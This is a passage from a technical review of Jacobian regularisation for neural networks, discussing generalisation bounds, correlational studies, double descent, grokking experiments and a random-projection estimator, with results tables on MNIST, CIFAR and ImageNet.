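Their training algorithm takes a gradient step that disturbs the hidden layers to raise the loss, then trains on the disturbed network. It does not penalise a Jacobian. The error of a 28-layer wide ResNet fell from 3.82% to 3.00% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.85% to 17.78% on CIFAR-100. These are the best validation errors reached during a single run, so they somewhat understate the error of both methods.

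All three bounds leave constants and logarithmic factors unspecified, so none of them gives an error rate that can be compared with a test result. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) states that bounds based on weight norms are vacuous for networks with more parameters than data, and can even get worse as generalisation improves.

Two theoretical papers from 2026 aim to tighten such bounds. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* studies random changes to the weights and uses each layer's parameter Jacobian to find the directions in which these changes matter. For layers of width h, this reduces one factor in the bound from h² to the number of classes, for example from 1,000,000 to 10 when the width is 1,000 and there are 10 classes. However, the argument relies on a first-order expansion, and its general estimate of the parameter Jacobian for ReLU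 networks is again a product of spectral norms. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* derives a bound for each trained network that is exponentially tighter than those based on products of norms. But those older bounds can be too large by many orders of magnitude, so the new one may still exceed 1.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) uses an inequality close to the original margin inequality. It divides a difference in score by the size of J along a single input direction, so a network may be sensitive in some directions and still get a good guarantee in others. Like the penalty, it evaluates J at the example itself, which is safe only where the network is nearly linear.

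### A bound on the penalty itself

The bound closest to Jacobian regularisation is that of Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*. Geometric complexity is the average of ‖J‖_F² on the logits, which is exactly the quantity that Jacobian regularisation adds to the loss. Their theorem covers every network whose geometric complexity over the data distribution is at most a₁ and whose mean output has length at most a₂. With probability at least 1 − η,

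test error ≤ (share of training examples with a lead of at most Δ) + 36√(πK)(a₂ + √(a₁ρ/η))/(Δn) + 3√(ln(2/η)/(2n))

Neither the depth of the network nor any weight norm appears. The constant ρ comes from assuming that the data satisfy the Poincaré inequality, which requires the variance of any function to be at most ρ times its average squared gradient, so a function whose gradient is small on average cannot vary much.

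This fails if the data form separate clusters, since a function can be constant on each cluster but take different values on different clusters. Munn and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that image distributions are connected, because one can morph an image smoothly into another. This is in tension with the original argument of Sokolić and colleagues, which needs the classes to be well apart, because ρ grows as the space between the classes becomes emptier.

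The theorem also has a more basic problem. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, which satisfies the assumption, and the labels are coin flips. A network that outputs −1 everywhere except for a narrow spike up to +1 at each positive training example fits the training set perfectly but is wrong on half of all new examples. A spike of width r has a squared slope of about 1/r² over a volume of about r^d, so in three or more dimensions its contribution to the geometric complexity vanishes as r shrinks. The network therefore meets the theorem's conditions however large n is, but the right-hand side tends to zero as n grows.

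The mistake appears to be in the covering step. Munn and colleagues count how many intervals cover the range of a single output, but the proof needs to cover the outputs on all n training points jointly. The example is an extreme form of the objection that Varga and colleagues raised, and it applies even to an average over the whole data distribution. A small average of ‖J‖_F² does not by itself guarantee a small generalisation gap. Something also has to prevent the spikes, whether the architecture, the optimiser or a limit on how fast J can change.

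Munn and colleagues leave open whether their bound is numerically informative. Their measurements do not depend on the theorem. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with true and with random labels, and found that geometric complexity rose during training at a rate comparable to that of the gap between training and test accuracy.

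## Does a small Jacobian go with good generalisation? Novak and colleagues, 2018

The argument of Sokolić and colleagues implies that networks with a smaller Jacobian tend to generalise better, but they checked this on only a small number of architectures. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained 335,671 networks with randomly chosen settings and found that the pattern holds more widely, at least for the softmax Jacobian measured at test points. It is less clear whether the smaller Jacobian causes the better generalisation.

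### The design

All the networks in the study were fully connected and had no biases. In the main experiment, their width ranged from 1 to 65,536 units and their depth from 2 to 65 layers. Novak and colleagues also varied the activation function, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and scale of the initial weights. They trained these networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Smaller experiments also used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

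For most comparisons, Novak and colleagues kept only the networks that classified every training image correctly, or 99.9% of the training images for CIFAR-100. This left 2,160 networks on CIFAR-10. They measured the generalisation gap as training accuracy minus test accuracy, so the gap equals the test error when training accuracy is 100%. The filter rules out lower training accuracy as the cause of a small gap. In Sokolić and colleagues' ImageNet experiment without augmentation, most of the reduction in the gap came from lower training accuracy.

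The number of parameters was a poor guide to generalisation. The best of the 2,160 networks had roughly 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data.

Novak and colleagues measure sensitivity by the Frobenius norm of the softmax Jacobian, ‖HJ‖_F, averaged over the test images, which requires no labels. They also count how often a short path near a test image crosses from one linear region of the network to another.

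### Near the data and away from it

Novak and colleagues first looked at how sensitivity varies within a single network. They trained a 20-layer ReLU network on MNIST 128 times and computed the Jacobian norm along closed curves through the input space. On a curve through three training digits, the norm dropped sharply near each digit. It was higher between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class. It stayed uniform on random ellipses, which never come near a realistic image.

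Some of this drop would occur in any network that fits its training data, because HJ shrinks at confident predictions even if J does not. The count of linear regions avoids this problem because it doesn't involve the softmax, and it showed the same pattern, with fewer boundaries between regions near the training digits.

### Comparing networks

Novak and colleagues then compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting. They compared true labels with random ones, training with and without data augmentation, ReLU with HardSigmoid (a piecewise linear version of the sigmoid), and mini-batch with full-batch training. In each case the option with the smaller generalisation gap also had the smaller Jacobian norm. The ReLU result is somewhat surprising, because ReLU units are unbounded and one might expect them to be more sensitive than units that saturate.

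The four comparisons are not equally informative. A network that has memorised random labels can only guess on the test set, so its gap is bound to be large, and the new finding is that its Jacobian is large too. In the full-batch comparison, the optimiser changed as well as the batch size, because the only full-batch method in the experiment was L-BFGS, which uses estimates of curvature to choose its steps. For the augmentation comparison, Novak and colleagues dropped the requirement of perfect training accuracy because few augmented networks met it. But they checked that each augmented network had a higher test accuracy than its partner, so the smaller gap was not just the result of a worse fit.

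Finally, they plotted the Jacobian norm against the generalisation gap for all the networks that fit their training data, and the two rose together on every dataset. They describe the relationship as strong but give no correlation coefficient. The count of linear regions did not work as a general measure, because it depends heavily on how many units the network has.

### Why the softmax Jacobian follows the loss

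Novak and colleagues mention in a footnote that the norm of the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well than the norm of the softmax Jacobian. They do not show the data, but in an appendix they offer an explanation that relates the softmax Jacobian's norm at a single test point to the cross-entropy loss at that point.

The row of the softmax Jacobian for the correct class y is the gradient of p_y with respect to the input. By the chain rule it is p_y(e_y − p)ᵀJ. Taking out the factor 1 − p_y gives

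∇p_y = p_y(1 − p_y) · (∇f_y − Σ_{j≠y} q_j ∇f_j), where q_j = p_j / (1 − p_y)

The weights q_j add up to 1, so the bracket is the gradient of the correct logit minus a weighted average of the gradients of the others. It measures how fast the correct logit's lead over the others can change with the input. Since ℓ = −log p_y, the factor in front equals e^(−ℓ)(1 − e^(−ℓ)) and depends only on the loss. It is about 0.01 at p_y = 0.99, rises to 0.25 at p_y = 0.5 (a loss of 0.69), and falls back to about 0.01 at p_y = 0.01.

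Novak and colleagues reach the same factor by a rougher route. They expand the squared length of the gradient, leave out the products between gradients of different logits, and assume that each logit gradient has about the same squared length M. This gives

√(K/(K − 1)) · √M · p_y(1 − p_y) ≲ ‖∇p_y‖ ≲ √2 · √M · p_y(1 − p_y)

The products they leave out are not zero in general. Omitting them changes the constants but not the overall shape, because the exact formula also contains p_y(1 − p_y). The argument depends on the bracket varying less from one test point to another than p_y(1 − p_y) does.

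The full norm also includes the rows for the other classes. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over nine wrong classes, Novak and colleagues' approximation stays near 0.3√M as p_y goes from 0 to 0.6, then falls to about 0.1√M at 0.9 and 0.01√M at 0.99. If nearly all the probability is on a single wrong class, every row is close to zero.

This matches what Novak and colleagues found at individual test points. The points with the largest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified points had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified ones, as the formula predicts for confident mistakes. So a small norm at one test image does not show that the prediction is correct.

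The formula also suggests that the norm could predict test error across networks largely by measuring their confidence. Suppose two networks have the same logit Jacobian, but one typically gives a test image's correct class a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.8. The factor p_y(1 − p_y) is about 16 times as large for the second network, so its softmax Jacobian is much larger, although its logits are no more sensitive to the input. Networks that are less confident on new images probably also make more mistakes on them, which would produce the correlation. The weaker result for the logit Jacobian fits this explanation. Novak and colleagues do not check it by comparing the norm with average confidence on the test images.

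### What the correlation can show

Even without this problem, the result would not show that lowering the Jacobian improves generalisation. Width, optimiser and augmentation may each improve generalisation in some other way and lower the Jacobian as a side effect. The paired comparisons hold the other settings fixed, but no pair differs in the Jacobian alone, so they don't show whether the Jacobian is part of the mechanism.

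The study does support Sokolić and colleagues in a weaker sense, because the norm tended to rise and fall with the gap. Without that correlation, it would have been hard to believe that their bound describes what matters in practice. Novak and colleagues limit their claim to image classification, where there is good reason to think that the true function changes little when the input changes slightly. They give weather forecasting as a task where this may not be so.

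### Geometric complexity

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, avoided the problem with confidence by measuring the logits. They introduced geometric complexity, which Munn and colleagues later used in their bound. They computed it on the training examples and asked which ordinary training choices lower it when the loss contains no Jacobian penalty.

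Most of the methods they tried lowered geometric complexity. In an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, it fell as they strengthened weight decay, a penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices, or a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. It also fell with a higher learning rate or a smaller batch, and in those experiments test accuracy rose at the same time, although every network reached a training loss of zero.

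They offer a partial explanation for the effects of learning rate and batch size. Gradient descent with step size h approximately follows the gradient of a modified loss, L + (h/4)‖∇L‖², where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the weights, so larger steps favour flatter regions of the loss. They also prove an inequality that, under certain conditions, links flatness to a small input-output Jacobian.

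One of their results appears to contradict Novak and colleagues. Replacing a larger share of the training labels with noise lowered geometric complexity, while Novak and colleagues found that random labels raised the Jacobian norm. The difference in measures may explain this, because noisy labels can make a network less confident. Lower confidence usually means smaller logits and a smaller logit Jacobian, but it also moves H further from zero, which tends to enlarge the softmax Jacobian. Novak and colleagues also kept only networks that had memorised every random label, which requires a much less smooth function than fitting the labels partially. In either case, lower geometric complexity is not always a sign of a better model, because we would not generally expect adding label noise to a clean dataset to raise test accuracy.

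Dherin and colleagues also added geometric complexity to the loss as a penalty, which is ordinary Jacobian regularisation. Test accuracy rose on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 as they increased the penalty over the range they tried.

### Double descent

As a network gains parameters, its test error first falls, then rises to a peak near the size at which the network can just fit the whole training set (the interpolation threshold), and then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. A useful measure of complexity should follow the same curve, but the number of parameters cannot, because it only increases as the network grows.

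Dherin and colleagues trained ResNets of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and found that geometric complexity peaked and then declined along with the test loss. The plot of test loss against geometric complexity was a noisy U-shape with the lowest loss at an intermediate value, so the network with the smallest Jacobian did not generalise best.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found the same peak in the spectral norm of the logit Jacobian, averaged over the training examples. They trained convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the labels randomised, and left out weight decay and batch normalisation so that no explicit regulariser could produce the effect. As the networks became wider, the norm rose until the interpolation threshold and then fell. Vision transformers behaved the same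 way. The peak also appeared when they measured the Jacobian on test images or random noise, so it is not limited to the training points.

The earlier *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) measures how sharply the loss itself changes as the input moves away from a training point. According to Dherin and colleagues, its results show that both the gradient and the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input follow double descent. For ReLU networks that Hessian is JᵀHJ, so this curvature-weighted version of the Jacobian also follows double descent.

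Gamba and colleagues also tracked the norm during training. At the start it was close to zero for every network, because the initial weights are small, and accuracy was close to chance. The norm had to grow for the network to fit the data. Wide networks fitted the training set quickly, and their norm levelled off soon afterwards. Networks near the interpolation threshold took much longer to fit it, and their norm kept rising as the training error fell.

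An untrained network has a small Jacobian norm but cannot classify. A small norm therefore suggests good generalisation only among networks that already fit the training data. A Jacobian penalty must be balanced against the training loss for the same reason that the contractive auto-encoder needs its reconstruction term.

### Intervening on the Jacobian: grokking

Experiments that deliberately change the Jacobian give better evidence about whether its size affects generalisation. Grokking is a convenient setting for them. In grokking, a network reaches perfect training accuracy early, but its test accuracy stays low for a long time before rising. Because the network fits the training data both before and after the rise, researchers can test whether shrinking the Jacobian makes the rise come earlier.

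Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *GrokAlign*, report that it does. GrokAlign is Jacobian regularisation on the logits under another name, with the norm estimated by Hoffman and colleagues' method. The new part is the explanation. Walker and colleagues call a network aligned at x if

J = c xᵀ

for some vector c, which means that every row of the Jacobian is a multiple of the input. They prove that a piecewise linear network which minimises the training loss, subject to a limit on ‖J‖_F² at each training point and with no constant term there, is aligned at all of those points.

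Without a constant term, the logits at x are Jx, so only the part of each row that points along x affects them. Any part at right angles to x adds to the norm without changing the training loss at x, so the best use of a limited norm is to put all of it along x. Suppose x has length 1 and the target logit is 5. The row 5x gives this logit and has norm 5. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 raises the norm to 7.1 and leaves the logit unchanged.

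A second theorem links alignment to robustness. If J has rank one (all its rows are multiples of a single vector v) and there is no constant term, the prediction changes only when a perturbation makes v·x negative. The smallest such perturbation has length v·x/‖v‖, which reaches its maximum of ‖x‖ when v points in the same direction as x. This holds only within the linear region around x. The true margin can be smaller, because it can't exceed the distance to the nearest training example that the network assigns to another class. If the two examples have equal length, that distance is less than ‖x‖ whenever the angle between them is below 60 degrees.

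Walker and colleagues conclude from these results that alignment causes grokking. That seems much too strong, because the first theorem concerns the training loss and holds for any labels, including random ones. A network that had memorised random labels under the same constraint would also be aligned, but it would not generalise.

### What GrokAlign achieved

The main experiment uses MNIST with deliberately oversized initial weights, a known way to produce grokking on images. The baseline already includes weight decay. Over ten random initialisations, the network reached 85% test accuracy with the penalty in 7.56 times fewer steps under cross-entropy and 1.69 times fewer under squared error. It took about 6.4 times less time under cross-entropy (6.31 in the main text, 6.41 in the table) and 1.46 times less under squared error.

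Walker and colleagues also did the reverse, adding a term that kept the average Jacobian norm relatively high, and the network did not grok. Together the two results are good evidence that the size of the Jacobian matters in this set-up, and stronger evidence than a correlation across networks.

The evidence for alignment is weaker. In one of the MNIST comparisons, the cosine similarity between the rows of J and the input reached about 0.28 with weight decay alone and about 0.51 with the penalty, where 1 would be perfect alignment. Test accuracy was 88.9% with weight decay alone and 91.8% with the penalty, so the network with little alignment generalised almost as well.

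The Jacobian penalty also improved robustness to adversarial perturbations. On 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional network became more robust during training with the penalty, but less robust during training with weight decay.

The method did not speed up grokking in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition (adding two numbers and taking the remainder). Such a transformer normally solves the task by learning an algorithm that requires it to adapt its embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers. Walker and colleagues suggest that the penalty favours a different solution, closer to ordinary classification. When they froze the embeddings so that the transformer could not learn the algorithm, the penalty did speed up grokking.

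### The follow-up on sparse data

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) repairs a gap in the first theorem. That theorem's proof chooses the Jacobian at each training point separately, but a real network's Jacobians all depend on the same weights, and two points in the same linear region have the same Jacobian. The new version applies only to data that are sparse relative to the model, which roughly means that aligned models can change the loss at one training point without affecting the others.

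The follow-up also measures alignment differently, using the leading singular vector of J (the input direction that J stretches most). GrokAlign tracked the sum of the rows of J, which takes only one backward pass to compute. Under cross-entropy, however, the optimal rows for the wrong classes exactly cancel the row for the correct class, so at the optimum the sum is zero and has no direction to compare with x. The follow-up mentions this in an appendix.

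When they trained on 2,000 MNIST digits, alignment decreased as they increased the amount of augmentation. This fits their theory, because augmentation makes the data less sparse. But augmentation usually helps generalisation, so alignment cannot explain in general why networks generalise.

The follow-up tests the penalty on five grokking tasks with fully connected networks. In the XOR task, the label depends on two entries of a 40,000-entry vector, and the rest are noise. In sparse parity, the label depends on whether the sum of the first three bits of a 40-bit string is odd or even. The epochs in the table are averages over ten initialisations.

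| Task | Accuracy that counts as grokked | Epochs, baseline | Epochs, with Jacobian penalty | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XOR | 95%, with and without added noise | 148 | 97 | 1.5 |
| Sparse parity | 90% | 2,000 | 101 | 19.8 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 80% | 2,070 | 329 | 6.3 |
| MNIST, squared error | 80% | 7,630 | 1,170 | 6.5 |
| Modular addition | 99% | 265 | 166 | 1.6 |

Of the three methods compared, only the penalty helped on every task. OrthoGrad, which changes the direction of the gradient steps, was 8.3 times faster than the baseline on sparse parity but never grokked modular addition or MNIST with squared error.

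The size of the speed-ups is harder to interpret. Walker and colleagues tried several strengths for the Jacobian penalty but only one strength of weight decay per task, so the table doesn't show how the penalty compares with well-tuned weight decay. The speed-ups also depend on the set-up. On MNIST with squared error, the speed-up had been 1.69 in the GrokAlign paper, which used a penalty a hundred times weaker and a threshold of 85%.

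The MNIST networks may also give the penalty an unusual advantage. They have four weight matrices and no biases, and the experiment multiplies all the initial weights by 4. This multiplies the Jacobian by 4⁴ = 256 and its squared norm by 65,536, but the sum of squared weights by only 16. At the start of training, the Jacobian penalty therefore creates extremely strong pressure to shrink the large weights that delay generalisation. Much of the gain on MNIST could come from quickly undoing a bad initialisation. This would not explain the result on sparse parity, where the paper describes no such scaling and the speed-up was the largest.

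In their experiments on 1,000 MNIST digits, with weight decay and adversarial training, moderate penalties left the Jacobian well above zero. With the largest penalties, the Jacobian went to zero at the training points and accuracy fell severely.

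## A cheap estimator and its effect on accuracy: Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019

When Sokolić and colleagues penalised the full Jacobian of a small MNIST network, each batch took ten times as long as usual, and on ImageNet they used a per-layer version instead. Hoffman and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation by estimating the penalty from one random combination of the logits. In their experiments and several others, the penalty often improved accuracy on clean data when labelled examples were scarce, and otherwise usually changed it little.

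### One random direction instead of K gradients

Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients during training, works backwards from a single number. One backward pass gives the derivatives of that number with respect to all the inputs. The squared Frobenius norm is a sum over the rows of J:

‖J‖_F² = Σ_k ‖∇f_k‖²

Each row of the Jacobian is the gradient of a different logit, so computing the exact penalty takes K backward passes, which is ten for MNIST and a thousand for ImageNet.

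The alternative is to mix the logits at random before differentiating. Let v be a vector of length 1 with one entry per class, pointing in a uniformly random direction. The weighted sum v·f(x) is a single number and its gradient with respect to x is vᵀJ, so one pass is enough. The squared length of this gradient is

‖vᵀJ‖² = Σ_j Σ_k v_j v_k (JJᵀ)_jk

Only the terms with j = k survive on average. Flipping the sign of one entry of v gives an equally likely vector, so v_j v_k averages to zero when j and k differ. The squared entries of v add up to 1 and all have the same average, which must therefore be 1/K. This gives

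‖J‖_F² = K · E‖vᵀJ‖²

where E is the average over v. For J = diag(2, 1), the example used earlier, write v = (cos θ, sin θ). Then vᵀJ = (2 cos θ, sin θ), and the estimate is 2(4 cos²θ + sin²θ) = 2 + 6 cos²θ. One draw gives a value between 2 and 8, and the mean is 5, as it should be.

The paper's formula for averaging several draws omits the factor K (C in the paper's notation), but its algorithm includes it. Implementing the formula as printed makes the penalty too weak by a factor of 10 on MNIST and 1,000 on ImageNet.

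Varga and colleagues had already published the same estimator in 2017, as Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge. They called it spectral regularisation, although it estimates the Frobenius norm, because ‖vᵀJ‖ can never exceed the spectral norm when v has length 1. In their main version, v is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Its squared entries average 1 instead of 1/K, so the estimate needs no factor K. The revised version of their paper mistakenly reverses this. The normal version is noisier, with a standard deviation of 5.8 in the example against 2.1 for vectors of length 1, but Varga and colleagues saw no difference between the two in training.

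### Noise, procedure and cost

Hoffman and colleagues add an analysis of the error. For a single draw, they show that the variance divided by the squared mean is at most

2(K − 1)/(K + 2)

for any network and any input. With ten classes this is 1.5, so the standard deviation can be 1.2 times the true value. The worst case is a Jacobian of rank one. The estimate is exact if all K singular values of J are equal (these are the factors by which J stretches space along its principal directions).

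An error of this size in a single estimate is acceptable because each training step averages over a batch. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws per image times the batch size. For 100 images with similar Jacobian norms, the worst-case standard deviation drops to about 12%. The gradient of the estimate with respect to the weights is also correct on average, because the distribution of v does not depend on the weights.

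At each training step, the program draws a vector of K standard normal numbers for each image in the batch and divides it by its length to get a random unit vector v. It multiplies each image's logits by that image's v, sums all the products over the batch and runs one backward pass from the total to the pixels. Since each image's logits depend only on its own pixels, this pass gives vᵀJ for every image. The program multiplies the squared length of each vᵀJ by K, averages the results over the batch and adds λ/2 times the average to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual backward pass to the weights then differentiates through these operations.

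Batch normalisation complicates this because, during training, it makes one image's logits depend on the other images in the batch. In *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022) solve the same problem for a related penalty by treating the batch's means and variances as constants while computing the penalty.

With one draw per image, training on MNIST took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty. The largest factor Hoffman and colleagues observed was about 2, for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. On MNIST with batches of 100, one draw, three draws and the exact penalty led to nearly the same test accuracy and Jacobian norm. Varga and colleagues likewise found no loss of accuracy from the approximation: with 2,000 MNIST digits they got 97.79% with random projections and 97.76% with the exact norm. (Hoffman and colleagues also derive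 an exact gradient formula for fully connected networks that needs no random draws, but it requires custom code for each type of layer.)

### Accuracy and robustness on MNIST

The main experiments use a small convolutional network with tanh units and λ = 0.01. Hoffman and colleagues chose this value based on accuracy on both clean images and images with random noise. They compared the penalty with weight decay and dropout, and tested each network on MNIST and on USPS, another, lower-resolution set of handwritten digits. They used no USPS images in training.

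| Regulariser | 1 image per class | 10 per class | 30 per class | All 60,000 images | Jacobian norm (all images) | USPS accuracy (all images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.2% | 83.3% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 32.9 | 80.4% |
| Weight decay | 49.9% | 84.3% | 91.2% | 99.2% | 4.6 | 83.3% |
| Dropout | 49.7% | 83.9% | 91.6% | 98.6% | 21.5 | 81.9% |
| Jacobian penalty | 49.3% | 84.5% | 91.3% | 99.0% | 1.1 | 81.3% |
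| All three | 51.7% | 86.3% | 92.7% | 99.1% | 1.2 | 85.7% |

On the full training set, the penalty made the Jacobian norm 30 times smaller, and accuracy went from 98.9% to 99.0%, which is within the margin of error. So a network can become far less sensitive to its inputs without generalising noticeably better.

Hoffman and colleagues regard none of the changes from a single regulariser as statistically significant when training examples are few. That may be slightly too cautious for 30 images per class, where the Jacobian penalty's gain of 0.9 points is about twice the margin of error of either accuracy. But weight decay and dropout gave about the same gain there, so the benefit is not specific to the Jacobian penalty. Combining all three worked best on the small training sets and on USPS. On USPS, the Jacobian penalty alone added 0.9 points, compared with 2.9 for weight decay alone.

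The smaller norm alone cannot show that the margins have grown, because it also depends on the scale of the logits. Hoffman and colleagues take it as confirmation, but their robustness tests are much better evidence. When they added random noise to the test images, the network with the Jacobian penalty kept its accuracy better than networks with weight decay or dropout.

They also tested the networks against two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the pixels in many small steps that each raise the loss. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, so it gives a better estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. The penalty made the network more resistant to both attacks, and it helped more than adversarial training did. However, the adversarial training was weak. It used one-step perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel, on a scale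 from 0 to 1, while the PGD attack could change each pixel by about 0.125.

In an appendix, Hoffman and colleagues vary the strength of the penalty. They report that the penalty can typically double the distance an image must move to fool a network, while losing little accuracy on clean images.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, Hoffman and colleagues reused the MNIST settings without any tuning. The table gives results for a convolutional network.

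| Regulariser | 1 image per class | 30 per class | All 50,000 images | Jacobian norm (all images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.9% | 26.6% | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 13.9% | 26.6% | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 12.9% | 31.4% | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 14.9% | 30.0% | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 15.0% | 33.4% | 78.6% | 5.2 |

Here the penalty did help with few examples, raising accuracy by 3.4 points at 30 images per class. With the full training set, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. A weaker penalty might have avoided this drop, because λ = 0.01 was a value for MNIST.

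The dropout row fits badly with the idea that networks with small Jacobians generalise well. Dropout gave the highest accuracy with the full training set, but also the largest Jacobian norm, well above that of the unregularised network. Novak and colleagues found their correlation for the softmax Jacobian across thousands of networks, and evidently it need not hold for the logit Jacobian across a handful of regularisers.

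The gains in robustness to noise and to the Carlini–Wagner attack carried over to CIFAR-10. The PGD results were mixed when Hoffman and colleagues combined the penalty with adversarial training. On ImageNet, they trained an 18-layer ResNet once for each of four values of λ. The penalty made the network harder to attack but did not visibly improve its robustness to random noise. They suspect the network was already robust to noise without the penalty.

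### Varga and colleagues: small training sets

Varga and colleagues were mainly interested in accuracy and concentrated on small training sets, where regularisation should matter most. They took 200 images per class from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 500 per class from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They used no data augmentation and repeated each experiment ten times. They also used weight decay for all the networks in the table.

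| Data | Training images | No gradient penalty | Random-projection penalty | Input-gradient penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 2,000 | 97.39% | 97.79% | 97.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 55.63% | 59.24% | 57.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 | 49.56% | 52.49% | 48.72% |
| TinyImageNet | 100,000 | 44.62% | 50.76% | not given |

Adding the random-projection penalty to weight decay improved accuracy on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, weight decay alone raised accuracy from 48.27% to 55.63%, while the Jacobian penalty alone raised it only to 50.41%. The gains in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* were also largest, in percentage points, on small training sets.

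The TinyImageNet gain of 6.1 points is the largest, but it is hard to check. The paper lists a penalty weight of 20,000 for this experiment, although the stated search range ends at 1.

The first version of the paper also includes a test on all of CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, but the later version omits this test. The random-projection penalty gave no useful improvement. Accuracy was 93.71% without it and 93.74% with the best of seven strengths, and the other six gave lower accuracy than no penalty. The input-gradient penalty reached 94.14%. Each figure comes from a single run, so even this 0.43-point gain over no penalty is uncertain.

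### Logits or probabilities

Varga and colleagues also tested their argument for penalising the Jacobian of the logits instead of the softmax Jacobian, which shrinks as the network becomes confident. With 2,000 MNIST training digits, the exact penalty gave 97.76% accuracy when applied to the logits and 97.63% when applied to the softmax probabilities. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was between the random-projection penalty (97.79%) and the softmax penalty. The softmax penalty was also consistently worse than the alternatives at other MNIST training set sizes.

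So the evidence favours the logits, but the effect is small. Fading alone doesn't determine how well a penalty works, because the input-gradient penalty also fades as the network fits its training data and was still the best method on MNIST at every training set size tested.

They add that penalties on the logits are less sensitive to the choice of strength, but the best strengths they list do not clearly support this. As the MNIST training set grew from 500 to 20,000 digits, the best strength varied by a factor of 30 for the random-projection penalty, 25 for the input-gradient penalty and 33 for the softmax penalty. A method can still work well over a wide range of strengths even if the best one changes, and Varga and colleagues report that theirs did.

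In another experiment, they addressed the objection that a network could be flat at the training points and steep everywhere else. They trained a network with five hidden layers on 100 noisy points from the curve sin(5x). A well-chosen penalty cut the error on the true curve to a tenth of the error without a penalty, and made the learned function smoother everywhere.

The network could have learned a staircase with a flat step at each training point. Varga and colleagues confirmed this by adding a copy of each point, shifted by 0.001 and with the same target value, and the network fitted these steps. Training did not find that solution when only the penalty favoured it. However, when they weighted the penalty too heavily, the network sometimes learned a sawtooth, for which the penalty was very high at the training points. The optimiser can therefore fail in other ways, and results on a one-dimensional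 curve are limited evidence about images.

### A kernel view

Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, treat the Jacobian penalty as one of several ways to approximate a single measure of complexity. Kernel methods map each input x to a point Φ(x) in a space with very many dimensions, and then use functions that are linear in Φ(x). Each such function f has a norm ‖f‖_H. For the kernel that Bietti and colleagues use, distances do not grow under the mapping, so

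|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖_H ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ ‖f‖_H ‖x − x′‖

A small norm therefore limits how fast f can change anywhere, not just at the training points. The space contains convolutional networks that have no biases and use a smooth approximation of the ReLU.

The natural penalty, ‖f‖_H, cannot be computed for a deep network, but it can be bounded. The norm of the gradient of f at any input is a lower bound, and so is the largest change in f under a small perturbation. An increasing function of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound. Jacobian penalties push down a lower bound, which does not guarantee that ‖f‖_H itself is small. Penalising the upper bound does give a guarantee, but that bound can be very loose, so Bietti and colleagues also try combining the two.

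For each class, their gradient penalty uses only the image in the batch with the largest squared gradient, instead of the usual average over the batch. This is closer to the margin theorem of Sokolić and colleagues, where the worst training example determines the bound.

The table shows test accuracy with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for an 11-layer VGG network (a plain convolutional network) and an 18-layer ResNet.

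| Method | VGG, augmented | VGG | ResNet, augmented | ResNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight decay | 51.32% | 43.95% | 44.85% | 37.09% |
| Limit on layers' spectral norms | 54.14% | 46.70% | 47.12% | 37.28% |
| Logit-gradient penalty | 54.80% | 46.37% | 48.99% | 44.97% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 55.19% | 43.88% | 49.30% | 44.65% |
| Logit-gradient penalty and limit | 55.24% | 46.80% | 49.06% | 44.92% |

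The logit-gradient penalty beat weight decay by 2.4 to 7.9 points. Adding the limit on the spectral norms helped the VGG network a little and made almost no difference to the ResNet. The kernel view motivates combining the two, but the gradient penalty alone gave most of the gain.

The approach also worked outside image classification. Bietti and colleagues trained networks to recognise families of related proteins from 100 sequences per task. Without augmentation, the average score (higher is better) was 0.432 with weight decay, 0.566 with the logit-gradient penalty and 0.583 with the limit on spectral norms. The best result, 0.631, came from combining that limit with a penalty on the effect of adversarial perturbations. They suggest that gradients are less useful here because sequences are discrete, so a gradient at one sequence may not describe how the network behaves at a neighbouring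 one.

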